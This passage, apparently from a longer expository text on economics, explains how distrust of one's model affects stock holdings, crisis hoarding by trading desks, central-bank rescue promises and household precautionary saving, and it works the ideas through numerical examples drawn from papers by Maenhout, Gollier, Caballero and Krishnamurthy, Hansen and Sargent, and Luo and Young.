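With κ = 3, the investor sells 25 of stock and banks the money, which raises the reserve from 50 to 75. Maenhout concludes that robustness "dramatically" lowers the demand for stocks.

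The formula relies on Maenhout's choice to let the penalty parameter θ vary with the investor's level of utility, which Pathak disputes. In the standard penalty version of robust control, θ is a fixed number of utils. Extra wealth adds less and less utility, so with γ above 1 the same distortion would do less harm to a richer investor, who would then seem to trust the model more. Maenhout's version avoids this and keeps the fraction in stocks the same at every level of wealth. Pathak objects that the link between the penalty and Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms depends on a constant θ. He instead derives the choice of a maxmin investor who limits the opponent's relative entropy at each moment. This investor applies Merton's rule after subtracting a fixed amount from the expected return. Balter, Maenhout and Xing (2023) later showed in *Model Ambiguity versus Model Misspecification in Dynamic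 Portfolio Choice and Asset Pricing* that the Lagrange multiplier on such a limit scales with wealth just as Maenhout had assumed, which answers much of the objection.

In any one market, Maenhout's rule and the fixed deduction can produce the same portfolio, but they produce different portfolios when the premium changes. The next table shows this for γ = 3 and volatility of 20 percent.

| Baseline premium | Full trust | Maenhout's rule, κ = 3 | Fixed deduction of 3 points |
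| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 6% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 9% | 75% | 37.5% | 50% |

An investor who follows Maenhout's rule owns some stock whenever the premium is positive, but the maxmin investor with a fixed deduction stays out of stocks whenever the premium is 3 percent or less, for the same reason that the banker refused to trade flood claims.

### What a century of data supports

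With κ = 3, the worst-case premium is 3 percent rather than the estimated 6. If volatility is 20 percent, the standard error of the average return after 100 years of data is 2 percentage points, so the worst case lies one and a half standard errors below the estimate. The detection error probability for the two models is about 23 percent after a century and 35 percent after 25 years. By that measure, halving one's stock holdings is a moderate response to the evidence.

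*Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (Aboussalah, 2026) makes this kind of calibration exact. The investor treats every model within a given relative entropy of the baseline as plausible. When that limit is below a threshold, an investor with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) behaves exactly like a more risk-averse investor who trusts the baseline. At the threshold, one of the plausible models implies that no risky position beats the safe account on average, and the investor holds no stock. The threshold is the same for every smooth, risk-averse utility function.

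Aboussalah sets the amount of doubt to cover a 95 percent confidence interval for the average return on the US market from 1926 to 2026. The logarithmic investor then acts as if relative risk aversion were 1.76 instead of 1, or 1.86 after correcting for how returns in one period relate to those in the next. If the investor saw the same average return and volatility in only 18.66 years of data, the confidence interval would reach down to a premium of zero, and the investor would own no stock. In the example with a 6 percent premium, the investor needs about 43 years of data, by the same calculation, before buying any stock. After 100 years, the investor with γ = 3 puts about 17 percent into stocks. The investor's safe reserve therefore shrinks as evidence accumulates, provided the estimate stays the same.

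### When everyone wants the reserve

One investor can sell stocks to another, but investors as a group must hold all the stocks that exist. If they all come to distrust the model and try to sell, prices fall until the premium is high enough that they are willing to hold the stocks despite their distrust. Suppose everyone in the example has κ = 3 and the average portfolio must still be half stocks. The premium then has to double to 12 percent, since 0.12/(6 × 0.04) is 0.5. The investors divide their wealth as before, and their wish for safety affects only prices.

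Maenhout reports that robustness raises the premium and lowers the safe interest rate, and that reasonable parameters generate a premium of 4 to 6 percent. Economists have found premiums of that size hard to explain with risk aversion alone. Gollier (2009) notes in *Portfolio choices and asset prices* that the standard model needs relative risk aversion above 40 to match the observed premium. But a high premium does not prove that agents distrust their models, because it depends only on the sum γ + κ.

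### When distrust raises the demand for stocks

Gollier shows that more ambiguity aversion does not always lower the demand for an uncertain asset. He uses the smooth ambiguity model, in which the investor weights the candidate models instead of looking only at the worst. Greater ambiguity aversion has the same effect on the portfolio as moving weight towards the models under which the investor does badly, and that shift does not always lead the investor to buy less.

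In his counterexample, the investor has wealth of 2 and puts 95 percent weight on model B and 5 percent on model A. The expected return is 40 percent under both models, but returns are more spread out under A.

| Return on the asset | Probability under model A | Probability under model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −100% | 20% | 20% |
| −25% | 15% | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | 20% |
| 75% | 35% | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 60% |
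| 125% | 30% | 0 |

The investor cares most about reaching wealth of 3, because each unit above that level adds only 0.3 times as much utility as a unit below it. Under model B, an investment of 1 is just enough to reach 3 when the asset doubles. Under model A, the most likely gain is 75 percent, and reaching 3 with that gain takes an investment of 4/3. Model A also gives the investor lower expected utility, so ambiguity aversion increases its weight. Gollier finds that the investment stays at 1 until the coefficient of ambiguity aversion reaches about 20, is 1.204 when the coefficient is 50, and approaches 4/3 as the coefficient grows without limit. The safe reserve therefore falls from 1 toward 2/3.

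Gollier also proves that demand must fall under certain conditions. The simplest is that the candidate models can be ranked so that, for any two of them, the probability of a given return under the better model, divided by its probability under the worse one, rises with the return (the monotone likelihood ratio order). If the return is only known to be at least as likely to exceed any given level under the better model, demand must still fall when relative risk aversion is 1 or less. If the models differ only in riskiness, as in the counterexample, demand must fall when relative prudence, a measure of how strongly risk to future income motivates saving, is between 0 and 2. When relative risk aversion is a constant γ, relative prudence equals γ + 1, so this condition also requires γ to be at most 1. Gollier does not find such limits convincing, because most economists think γ is higher.

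A more familiar case behaves as expected. Suppose that returns are normally distributed with variance s², and that the investor's uncertainty about their mean is also normal, with variance s₀². If the investor also has constant absolute risk aversion A and constant relative ambiguity aversion b, the amount invested is

m/(A(s² + (1 + b)s₀²)),

where m is the average premium across the candidate models. Ambiguity aversion multiplies only the variance that comes from not knowing the mean. It always lowers demand, by an amount that disappears as the investor learns the mean. Gollier compares the reversal to a Giffen good, one that people buy more of when its price rises, and calls it rare.

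Three papers from 2026 support that judgment. Borgonovo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity*, study a fund manager whose option-like bonus gives them a reason to gamble when the fund is slightly short of the level that triggers it. Ambiguity aversion shifts the manager's beliefs towards bad outcomes, which narrows the range of situations that lead to gambling and lowers exposure to risky assets. *Path-Space Robust Bayesian Portfolio Selection* (2026) finds that a robust investor aims at a target that calls for less exposure, and that the robust policy then reduces that exposure further.

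*Mean-Variance Optimization in Ambiguous Financial Markets with Learning* (2026) reports that more ambiguity-averse investors choose final wealth with a lower average and variance. When ambiguity aversion is very high, the investor's final wealth falls if the stock price ends extremely high, although one would normally expect a stockholder to gain.

### Several uncertain assets

An investor who distrusts one stock can move into another instead of the safe account. Vardas and Xepapadeas (2004), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings*, show that with two risky assets, distrust can increase holdings of one and reduce holdings of the other, and can raise total risky holdings above what Merton's rule prescribes.

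For example, suppose home stocks have a premium of 3 percent and volatility of 10 percent, while foreign stocks have a premium of 9 percent and volatility of 30 percent. Their correlation is 0.5, and γ is 4. The investor trusts the home figures but thinks the foreign premium could be anywhere from 6 to 12 percent. The maxmin investor chooses as if the foreign premium were 6 percent.

| Investor | Foreign stocks | Home stocks | Safe account |
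| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusts a foreign premium of 9% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Considers 6% to 12% possible | 5.6% | 66.7% | 27.8% |

The investor sells 11 points of foreign stocks and buys nearly 17 points of home stocks, partly with money from the safe account. The two markets tend to move together, so selling the volatile foreign stocks lets the investor take on a larger amount of the calmer home stocks. The holding of foreign stocks, whose odds the investor does not trust, shrinks by two thirds, even though the lower safe balance alone would suggest that distrust had made the investor bolder. Vardas and Xepapadeas point out that a robust investor may hold more of the asset with less ambiguity.

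An investor who has no safe account and distrusts all stocks equally has no more trusted asset to move money into. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal showed in 2012 that dividing money equally among the available assets becomes optimal as ambiguity grows. An investor with no opinion about which stock is best might do the same, but this investor has a clear best estimate and gradually stops acting on it.

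To see why, suppose that the baseline expected returns are 10 percent for stock A and 6 percent for stock B. The estimates may be wrong in any combination, as long as the squares of the two errors add up to no more than ε². If the investor puts fractions w and 1 − w into A and B, the lowest expected return is

0.10w + 0.06(1 − w) − ε√(w² + (1 − w)²).

The square root is smallest when w is one half, because splitting the money evenly exposes the investor least to an error about either stock.

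| Possible error ε | In stock A | In stock B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 points or less | 100% | 0% |
| 8 points | 69% | 31% |
| 20 points | 57% | 43% |
| 40 points | 54% | 46% |

With possible errors of 20 points, the best mix of A and B has a worst-case return of about −6 percent. If a safe account pays 2 percent, the investor puts everything there instead. Aboussalah proves more generally that when ambiguity is high and a safe asset is available, the investor holds only that asset.

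### What a long-term investor fears

Maenhout's opponent lowers the expected return by the same amount every year. Balter and colleagues allow a wider range of mistakes. Their investor assumes that each year's return is independent of the last but suspects this may be wrong. The opponent faces a single limit on total relative entropy over the whole horizon and can distort returns more after some outcomes than after others.

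The investor's fears then depend on risk aversion, γ. If good returns tended to follow poor ones, stocks would be safer over a long horizon than over a short one, because later gains would tend to offset losses. An investor with γ above 1 values that protection, so in the worst-case model a bad year instead makes another bad year more likely. An investor with γ below 1 prefers good years to follow one another, and so fears that good years lead to bad ones. When γ is 1, the investor looks only one period ahead and fears neither pattern.

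Balter and colleagues illustrate this with a two-period example. In each period, stocks rise by 25 percent with probability 0.7 and otherwise fall by 20 percent, while the safe return is 2.5 percent. An investor with risk aversion γ = 2 who fully trusts the model puts about 95 percent of wealth into stocks. That share falls to roughly 70 percent with an entropy budget of 0.01 and to roughly 55 percent with a budget of 0.04.

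Their most distinctive result is that an investor with γ above 1 holds a smaller fraction of wealth in stocks after a fall than after a rise, even though returns are independent under the baseline. The effect is very small over two periods. In their continuous-time model, risk-averse investors who are impatient enough can become so pessimistic after a series of losses that they leave the stock market altogether. The safe reserve then grows as a share of wealth while wealth falls, which is the opposite of accumulation.

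In *Robust Portfolio Rules and Detection-Error Probabilities for a Mean-Reverting Risk Premium*, Maenhout finds that when the risk premium fluctuates around an average, an investor who distrusts the baseline model holds a smaller fraction of wealth in stocks, but a larger share of those stocks serves as a hedge against changes in future returns. The fraction in stocks falls less than it would with independent returns, because the baseline and worst-case models are easier to tell apart using data.

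### Hoarding for fear of being last

In the models so far, an investor who moved into the safe asset harmed nobody else. *Collective Risk Management in a Flight to Quality Episode* (Caballero and Krishnamurthy, 2008) studies a crisis in which each agent's caution leaves less for the others. The agents could be the trading desks of an investment bank, each of which puts the same amount of cash into a common pool. A first wave of trouble may hit half the desks, which then need cash at once, and a second wave may follow and hit the other half. Every desk knows the chances of each wave and its own overall chance of needing cash, but not whether it is more likely than the others to be in the second wave, when the pool may be nearly empty.

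For example, suppose each desk brings 100. There is a 20 percent chance of a first wave and a 10 percent chance of both a first and a second. Utility is logarithmic in the cash a desk receives when it is hit, and cash left over after the crisis is worth nothing. (Caballero and Krishnamurthy give leftover cash some value.) A desk that considers itself average has a 10 percent chance of being hit in the first wave and a 5 percent chance of being hit in the second.

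| Doubt about a desk's place in the order | Cash if hit in the first wave | Cash if hit in the second wave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 133 | 67 |
| Up to 1 percentage point | 120 | 80 |
| 2.5 points or more | 100 | 100 |

Desks without doubts agree to give more to those hit first, because a first wave is twice as likely as a second. Under this agreement, a maxmin desk's worst case is to be hit in the second wave. If it doubts its probabilities by one percentage point, it acts as if its chance of being in the first wave were 9 percent and in the second 6 percent, so it asks for more cash to be set aside for the second. Once the payments are equal, its place in the order no longer matters, and further doubt has no effect. The agreement is then a perfect hedge, like betting on both colours in Ellsberg's urn.

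Each desk's fear is reasonable by itself, but the fears cannot all be right. At the equal payment, every desk acts as if it had a 7.5 percent chance of being in each wave. Since each wave hits half the desks, this could be true for all of them only if both waves had a 15 percent chance, and every desk knows the true chances are 20 and 10 percent. Together, the desks are insuring against everyone being later than average, which they know is impossible.

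The fearful agreement does worse in the likelier crisis, when only one wave comes. The desks in trouble use two thirds of the pool under the trusting agreement but only half under the fearful one, which leaves the other half with desks that turn out not to need it. Across all possible outcomes, the fearful agreement lowers the desks' average utility by as much as if they had kept the trusting agreement but each lost about 5.5 percent of its cash.

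Caballero and Krishnamurthy connect the model to several crises. After Russia defaulted in 1998, desks in unrelated markets had reason to worry that others would use up the bank's capital first. Each desk could protect itself by demanding that the bank commit more capital to it, but this left less for any single market in trouble. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, regulators feared that banks would hold back cash until payments between them stalled. The model requires both doubt and scarcity, because if every desk had enough cash to cover its own needs, it would not matter which desk drew on the bank's capital first.

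### A promise to rescue the last

A central bank that maximises the desks' average utility would move cash back to the first wave, even if it had no better information than the desks and were just as averse to ambiguity. Average utility depends only on the chances of the two waves, which everyone knows. Caballero and Krishnamurthy point out that any desk would reach the same conclusion if it had to choose for the group.

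A critic could reply that the desks are not making a mistake. If a desk values the peace of mind of avoiding its worst case, the fearful agreement is what it wants, and the central bank has nothing to correct. Caballero and Krishnamurthy accept that their result depends on giving some weight to the utility that desks get from actually using cash. They defend this by imagining the same crisis repeated many times, with each desk's place in the order redrawn each time. Each desk would then be late no more often than average, so the trusting agreement would serve it better. This argument is strong for firms that go through many crises, but less so for a desk that may not survive its first.

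Instead of taking over the pool, the central bank can act as a lender of last resort, promising to add cash only if a second wave comes. Suppose the desks have one point of doubt and the central bank promises 10 to every desk hit in the second wave. The desks then need less of their own cash for that case and rearrange their agreement.

| Policy | Cash in the first wave | Cash in the second wave | Expected cost to the central bank per desk |
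| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No promise | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| 10 for each desk hit in the second wave | 126 | 84 | 0.5 |
| 10 for each desk hit in the first wave | 126 | 84 | 1.0 |

More than half of the promised support reaches desks in the first wave, where the central bank pays nothing. Desks without doubts would also rearrange their agreement, but they would gain only the direct value of the promise, because their agreement was already the best one for the average desk. Fearful desks gain more because they had set aside too little for the first wave. They cut their own protection against a second wave, as people who worry that public insurance makes firms careless would expect, but average utility rises because they had too much of that protection.

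If the central bank helps the first wave instead, the desks move their own cash to the second, which undoes part of the help. The final payments are the same as when it helps the second wave, but the expected cost is twice as high. This is why Caballero and Krishnamurthy insist that the central bank lend last. Its promise also has to be credible, since the main benefit comes from what the desks do when they believe it. If the direct benefit of paying in a second wave is smaller than the cost, the central bank will be tempted to break the promise when that wave arrives.

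### Whether the desks accumulate

In the model, each desk starts with 100 in cash and cannot obtain more, so the desks are not building up cash, as newspapers suggest when they call this behaviour hoarding. Doubt changes only which desks may use this fixed pool and when. The social loss arises because the pool is too small, not because anyone has taken more than before.

The desks might still want to bring more reserves if they could. With logarithmic utility, the worst-case value of one extra unit per desk is 0.15/100, the chance of needing cash divided by the amount already there. Doubt about the order does not enter this formula, so it does not make the desks willing to pay more for extra reserves. With relative risk aversion of 2, an extra unit is worth about 3 percent more when the desks are fully hedged against the order than when they have no doubts, which gives them a small reason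 to accumulate.

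## Saving more: consumers who distrust their income forecasts

A household can own more next year by spending less this year, whereas a trading desk in a crisis can only share out cash that already exists. Economists often study the household's choice with the permanent income model. In Robert Hall's 1978 version, a consumer spends in each period the amount that their wealth and expected income could sustain indefinitely.

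The model makes two simplifying assumptions. First, utility in each period is −½(b − c)², where c is consumption and b is a satiation point, the level at which the consumer wants nothing more. Second, βR = 1, where the discount factor β is the weight the consumer gives to utility one period later and R is the amount that one unit of savings grows to in a period. Interest therefore gives the consumer no reason to delay spending or bring it forward.

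With β = 0.95, R is about 1.053. A permanent raise of 1 then increases spending by 1. A one-off bonus of 1 increases it by only 0.05, because the consumer saves the rest and spends only the interest. The consumer also saves when they expect their income to fall, but greater income risk does not make them save more.

Suppose a consumer with quadratic utility has a satiation point of 100 and will spend 50 next year. The marginal utility of one more unit of spending is the shortfall from satiation, which is 50. If the consumer will instead spend 40 or 60 with equal odds, the extra unit is worth 60 or 40, which still averages 50. The risk makes the consumer worse off but does not make savings more useful. With logarithmic utility, an extra unit is worth 1/c, where c is spending, and the average of 1/40 and 1/60 is about 4 percent more than 1/50. A consumer with logarithmic utility would therefore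 save more, which economists call precautionary saving. Quadratic utility removes this motive, so any extra saving must come from distrust.

### Saving against a worse forecast

*Consumption and Saving Under Knightian Uncertainty* (Miao, 2003) gives the simplest case. Suppose a consumer earns 100 this year and expects to earn 100 on average next year. The interest rate is zero, and both years matter equally. A consumer who trusts this forecast saves nothing. A maxmin consumer who thinks average income next year could be as low as 90 plans for 90 and saves 5, which allows spending of 95 in both years. If the original forecast is right, they will have 105 to spend next year.

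This is accumulation rather than hedging, because the consumer enters next year with 5 more than a consumer who trusts the forecast. In general, the extra saving equals the worst-case fall in average income divided by 1 + R. The consumer saves more even with quadratic utility because distrust lowers the average income they plan for, while risk only spreads income around the same average.

In Miao's model, the worst-case fall is proportional to the standard deviation of income, because a larger forecasting error can go undetected in noisier data. If the standard deviation halves, saving due to distrust also halves. Ordinary precautionary saving due to risk, which arises with exponential utility, falls to a quarter because it depends on the variance. Distrust can therefore account for much of a household's precautionary saving even when its income is fairly stable.

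### Bad news that lasts

In 1999, Lars Hansen, Thomas Sargent and Thomas Tallarini added an imagined opponent to Hall's model of the consumer. In each period, the opponent can shift the average of the income shocks, but incurs a penalty of θ times the square of the shift, where the shift is measured in standard deviations.

A temporary loss of income does little harm because the consumer can spread it over many periods, but a lasting loss does much more. Harm also grows with the square of consumption's shortfall from its satiation level, so the opponent gains most by lowering income when the shortfall is already large. In the worst-case model, income losses therefore last longer, and one disappointment tends to follow another.

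Let m = b − c be the shortfall. For a consumer who trusts the baseline, it follows a random walk:

m(next period) = m + αw,

where w is a standard normal shock and α is the standard deviation of the change in consumption. The opponent's shift is proportional to m, so the worst-case model becomes

m(next period) = ζm + αw,

with ζ above 1. Under the baseline, a shock that raises the shortfall by 1 is still expected to add 1 many periods later. In the worst case, its effect grows by a factor of ζ every period.

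The consumer chooses spending so that a unit spent today is worth as much as a unit saved for next period. The saved unit is worth βR times next period's expected shortfall. The opponent raises this expected shortfall, so under the old plan a saved unit would be worth more than a spent one. The consumer therefore spends less and saves more today, until the two values are equal again. If the baseline is correct, the feared bad news does not arrive, and consumption tends to rise over time.

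Hansen and Sargent show that the size of the shocks affects the decisions of a consumer who distrusts the model, but not those of one who trusts it, because larger shocks let the opponent do more damage for the same penalty.

### Distrust acts like patience

Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini proved that data on consumption and saving alone cannot show whether consumers save because they distrust their income forecasts or because they are patient. QuantEcon's *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings* sets out two versions of the result.

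- Start with a trusting consumer for whom βR = 1. As long as θ is not too small, a distrustful consumer with a lower discount factor makes exactly the same choices. That discount factor is β̂ = β(1 − α²/(θ(1 − β))).
- Start with a distrustful consumer for whom βR = 1. A trusting consumer with a higher discount factor, β̃, makes exactly the same choices.

Distrust raises saving, so a distrustful consumer must be less patient than the original consumer to behave the same way. Economists often summarise this first result by saying that distrust is equivalent to impatience, which wrongly suggests that distrustful people save less. To illustrate the difference, consider three consumers who all face R = 1/0.95, where the distrustful one has θ of about 15.

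| Attitude to the model | Discount factor | Expected shortfall under the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusts it | 0.95 | Stays the same |
| Distrusts it | 0.9215 | Stays the same |
| Trusts it | 0.9215 | Grows by 3.1% each period |

The first two consumers make identical choices, so seeing the effect of distrust requires comparing the second with the third, who is equally impatient. The third spends more at first and runs down their wealth, while the second keeps theirs.

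Hansen and Sargent illustrate the second theorem with parameters estimated from US data. A distrustful consumer with a quarterly discount factor of 0.9971 saves like a trusting one with a discount factor of 0.99953. In annual terms, distrust has the same effect as lowering the consumer's discount rate from about 1.2 percent to 0.2 percent. So an economist cannot tell from a household's spending records whether it builds up wealth because it distrusts its income forecast or because it is patient.

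### How bad the worst case can be

QuantEcon works through an example with β = 0.95. Permanent income shocks have a standard deviation of 0.15, and temporary ones 0.30. Consumption responds fully to the permanent shock but only by 0.05 per unit to the temporary one, so

α² = 0.15² + (0.05 × 0.30)² = 0.0227.

The permanent shock accounts for 99 percent of this variance, although it is half as large as the temporary one. Errors about temporary income would therefore do the consumer little harm.

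The table shows the first theorem's worst case at several levels of distrust. The last column gives the detection error probability after 40 quarters of data. QuantEcon measures distrust by σ = −1/θ, where σ does not denote volatility.

| σ | θ | Worst-case persistence ζ | Equivalent discount factor β̂ | Detection error, 40 quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Infinite | 1 | 0.95 | 50% |
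| −0.066 | 15.1 | 1.031 | 0.9215 | 33% |
| −0.099 | 10.1 | 1.047 | 0.907 | 23% |
| −0.110 | 9.1 | 1.053 | 0.9025 | 20% |

The last row is at the breakdown point, beyond which the problem has no solution. The harm in each period, measured by the discounted square of the shortfall, changes by a factor of β̂ζ² from one period to the next. At σ = −0.066 this factor is 0.98, so the total harm is finite. At σ = −0.110 it reaches 1, and the opponent can make the total harm infinite. The breakdown point is σ = −(1 − β)²/α². Doubling the permanent shock would move it to about −0.028.

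Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini regarded detection error probabilities above 20 percent as plausible. With ten years of data, this allows almost every level of distrust short of the breakdown point. With 160 quarters, the error at σ = −0.066 falls from 33 percent to 2 percent, so the same fear is no longer reasonable. (The example is only an illustration, since it implies an interest rate of about 5 percent a quarter.)

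Real income data are consistent with this kind of fear. In the 1999 paper's estimates, based on US data from 1970 to 1996, 99.8 percent of the most persistent part of an income shock survives from one quarter to the next, which makes it almost impossible to distinguish from a permanent shock. QuantEcon reproduces these estimates.

### Where the wealth goes

To find out how much the consumer accumulates, one has to hold patience fixed. Luo and Young (2013), in *Consumption, Market Price of Risk, and Wealth Accumulation under Induced Uncertainty*, solve this case with βR = 1. Let C be the amount a trusting consumer with the same wealth would spend. A distrustful consumer spends

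C − k(b − C), where k = Π/(1 − Π) and Π = Rω²/θ.

Here ω is the standard deviation of news about lifetime resources (wealth plus the present value of future income). The extra saving, k(b − C), is proportional to how far consumption C falls short of the satiation level b.

These savings earn interest in the next period, which raises the affordable level of spending C by (R − 1)k(b − C) on average. The expected shortfall b − C is therefore multiplied by 1 − (R − 1)k each period, so it approaches zero and expected consumption approaches b. Average wealth approaches (b − y)/(R − 1), where y is average labour income. Interest on that amount covers the gap between y and the satiation level b, so average saving approaches zero.

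Luo and Young use an interest rate of 2 percent a year and a satiation point of 3.5 times income. Suppose average income is 100 and Π is 0.05, so k is about 0.053. A consumer who starts with no wealth saves 0.053 × 250, or about 13, in the first year. The table shows what happens on average if the baseline is correct. A trusting consumer would spend 100 every year and accumulate no wealth.

| Year | Expected spending | Expected wealth |
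| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 87 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 131 |
| 40 | 98 | 516 |
| 100 | 113 | 1,250 |
| Long run | 350 | 12,500 |

After 40 years of work, the distrustful consumer has wealth of about five times their annual income and still spends less than the trusting consumer. Their expected spending overtakes the trusting consumer's after about 49 years. Under the worst-case model, bad news reduces lifetime resources by 13 in the first year, which is exactly the amount the consumer saves. The consumer therefore saves just enough to keep expected consumption constant if the worst case is true, and becomes rich only because the baseline is better than the worst case.

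### What limits the accumulation

The breakdown point limits how much distrust the model can represent, but it does not cap wealth. In Luo and Young's version, the corresponding condition is Π < 1, and planned saving grows without limit as Π approaches 1.

Data impose a tighter limit. In the calibration, the yearly income shock has a standard deviation of 15 and each shock fades by a fifth every year, so news about lifetime resources has a standard deviation of about 68. Over 65 years of data, Π = 0.05 gives a detection error probability of about 22 percent. Doubling Π to 0.1 raises first-year saving to 28 but cuts that probability to 5 percent. A consumer who guards only against models with a detection error probability of at least 20 percent would save about 14 in the first year. That amount would barely change with a lower satiation point, because it depends on how much bad news could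 go undetected. A consumer whose distrust fell as evidence accumulated would also save less, with first-year saving roughly halving if there were four times as much data.

The satiation point sets the ceiling on long-run wealth, but in this example the consumer needs more than 600 years to cover half the distance to it. When θ is fixed, distrust oddly adds less to the saving of richer consumers, because they are closer to satiation. Nobody can observe the satiation point, and lowering it from 350 to 150 would reduce long-run wealth from 12,500 to 2,500.

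The ceiling disappears with exponential utility, which has no satiation point. Luo, Nie and Young (2015) find in *Robust Permanent Income in General Equilibrium* that distrust then adds a fixed amount to saving in every period. Precautionary saving is proportional to (1 + ϑ)γ, where γ is absolute risk aversion and ϑ measures distrust. A consumer who fully trusts the model (ϑ = 0) still does some precautionary saving, and raising ϑ to 1 doubles it. When the interest rate matches the consumer's impatience, expected wealth grows indefinitely.

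### When everyone saves

In the economy that Luo and colleagues study, consumers can save only by lending to one another, so average saving must be zero. When more distrust makes everyone want to save more, the interest rate falls until people's impatience offsets their desire to save.

For permanent income shocks with standard deviation s, their saving formula implies an interest rate of

r = δ − ½γ²(1 + ϑ)s²,

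where δ is the rate at which consumers discount the future. Suppose average income is 1, s is 0.1, γ is 2 and δ is 5 percent. The interest rate is 3 percent if consumers trust the model and 1 percent if ϑ is 1. If the rate stayed at 3 percent, each distrustful consumer would try to save a third of average income every year. At 1 percent, they save nothing on average, and their caution shows up only in the interest rate.

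Luo and colleagues report that the average real risk-free rate in the United States was about 1 percent from 1985 to 2014. A model in which consumers fully trust their income forecasts requires a risk aversion of 10 to match that rate, while a model in which they distrust their forecasts requires much less. As with the share premium, though, a low interest rate could reflect either risk aversion or distrust.

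Luo and Young instead keep the interest rate fixed and consider a population in which people die and leave their wealth to newcomers. Without income growth, average wealth settles at the satiation ceiling regardless of the amount of distrust. With growth of 2 percent a year, more distrust raises the ratio of wealth to income. In their example, raising the penalty 10 percent, which makes consumers slightly more trusting, cuts this ratio by 85 percent. We can learn little from such a sensitive result about how much wealth distrust creates in a real economy.

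### Consumers who pay limited attention

Luo and Young also study consumers who cannot track their finances perfectly. Each period they receive a noisy signal of their lifetime resources and only partly correct their estimate. Their own errors add another source of surprises for the opponent to distort.

If each signal corrects only a tenth of the error and the interest rate is 2 percent, the variance of surprises rises by 57 percent. In the earlier example, this raises Π from 0.05 to about 0.08 and first-year saving from 13 to 21. So a distrustful consumer who rarely checks their accounts saves more than one who watches them closely.

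The consumer may also distrust the rule they use to update their estimate. This distrust instead reduces saving, because it leads them to give more weight to new signals, which lowers their uncertainty. The change is modest. In one of Luo and Young's examples, stronger distrust of the rule raises the weight on new signals from 58 to 60 percent. So more distrust does not always mean more saving, even when all the uncertainty is about income.

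### Ambiguity prudence

In the smooth ambiguity model that Gollier used, a function φ turns expected utility under each candidate model into a score, and the consumer averages the scores. The consumer is ambiguity-averse if φ is concave, meaning that each further increase in expected utility raises the score by less. Ambiguity aversion alone does not guarantee that the consumer will save more when future income becomes ambiguous.

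Berger (2014), in *Precautionary saving and the notion of ambiguity prudence*, derived conditions for this extra saving and linked them to a trait he called ambiguity prudence. Aurélien Baillon used the same term for a property of φ alone, that its slope falls more and more slowly as expected utility rises (φ‴ > 0). Osaki and Schlesinger (2014), in *Precautionary Saving and Ambiguity*, showed that this property does not guarantee extra saving.

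Suppose two equally weighted models forecast the same average income but different amounts of risk. Utility from consumption is quadratic, so saving a little more raises expected utility by the same amount under both models. Expected utility next year is 1 under one model and 3 under the other. The table shows the sure level of utility that the consumer finds as good as not knowing which model is right, and how much this level rises for each unit of expected utility that saving adds under both models.

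| Score φ(z) | Ambiguity aversion as utility rises | Equivalent sure utility | Gain per unit added | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| log z | Falls | 1.73 | 1.15 | More |
| −exp(−z) | Stays the same | 1.57 | 1.00 | No change |
| z − z²/10 | Rises | 1.84 | 0.95 | Less |

In the first row, saving has an additional benefit because a better-off consumer minds the ambiguity less, whereas in the last row they mind it more. The exponential score in the middle row leads to no extra saving, even though it has the property Baillon called ambiguity prudence.

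The penalty version of robust control corresponds to the middle row, but the result of Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini differs from the one there because their consumer worries about average income. When the model with lower expected utility also forecasts lower income, savings are worth more under that model, and ambiguity aversion gives it more weight. Osaki and Schlesinger show that this effect raises saving whenever the models can be ranked from better to worse in a suitable way. It is the only effect in the middle row, so distrust increases saving there. If ambiguity aversion rises with expected utility, the two effects work in opposite directions, and saving can rise or fall.

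Baillon found a result more favourable to saving by applying φ to utility in both periods. Ordinary prudence and ambiguity prudence together then guarantee extra saving. Osaki and Schlesinger object that, under this approach, a consumer with quadratic utility would save more even with only one model and no ambiguity, because φ also strengthens the desire to smooth consumption over time.

The results also depend on how utility in one period relates to utility in the next. *Revisiting precautionary saving under ambiguity* (Peter 2019) drops the assumption that lifetime utility is a sum of separate yearly amounts. Ambiguity and greater ambiguity aversion then both raise saving, even without ambiguity prudence in Baillon's sense. In a more general model, Suen (2022) finds three sets of sufficient conditions that combine attitudes to risk and ambiguity with the willingness to shift consumption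 over time.

### When the savings themselves are uncertain

So far, the consumer has been unsure about income but could save at a known interest rate. If the return on savings is ambiguous, saving more also exposes the consumer to more ambiguity. Miao shows that the effect of ambiguity on saving then depends on relative risk aversion.

Suppose a consumer has 100 today and no income next year, and gives both years equal weight. Under the baseline, each unit saved returns 1.2, but the consumer thinks it could return as little as 0.9. The return is the same in every state, so there is no ordinary risk.

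| Relative risk aversion | Saving if the consumer trusts 1.2 | Saving if 0.9 is possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 54.5 | 47.4 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 47.7 | 51.3 |
| 4 | 46.6 | 52.0 |

A lower return makes saving less rewarding, which encourages the consumer to spend now. It also leaves them poorer next year, which encourages them to save. When risk aversion is 1, as with logarithmic utility, the two effects cancel. Above 1, the second effect is stronger, so distrust raises saving. But even the most cautious consumer in the table, who saves more because they expect a lower return, has only 46.8 next year under the worst-case model, compared with the 55.9 that a trusting consumer expects.

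In Miao's model, the same number measures both risk aversion and reluctance to shift consumption over time. *Robust Optimal Consumption, Investment and Reinsurance for Recursive Preferences* (Dadzie, Kuissi-Kamdem and Ndengo, 2025) uses recursive preferences, which separate the two, for an insurer that distrusts its models of both claims and share returns. The insurer invests, pays out money as consumption and must meet a fixed liability after ten years. In the paper's numerical examples, an insurer that distrusts its models consumes less at the start than one that trusts them.

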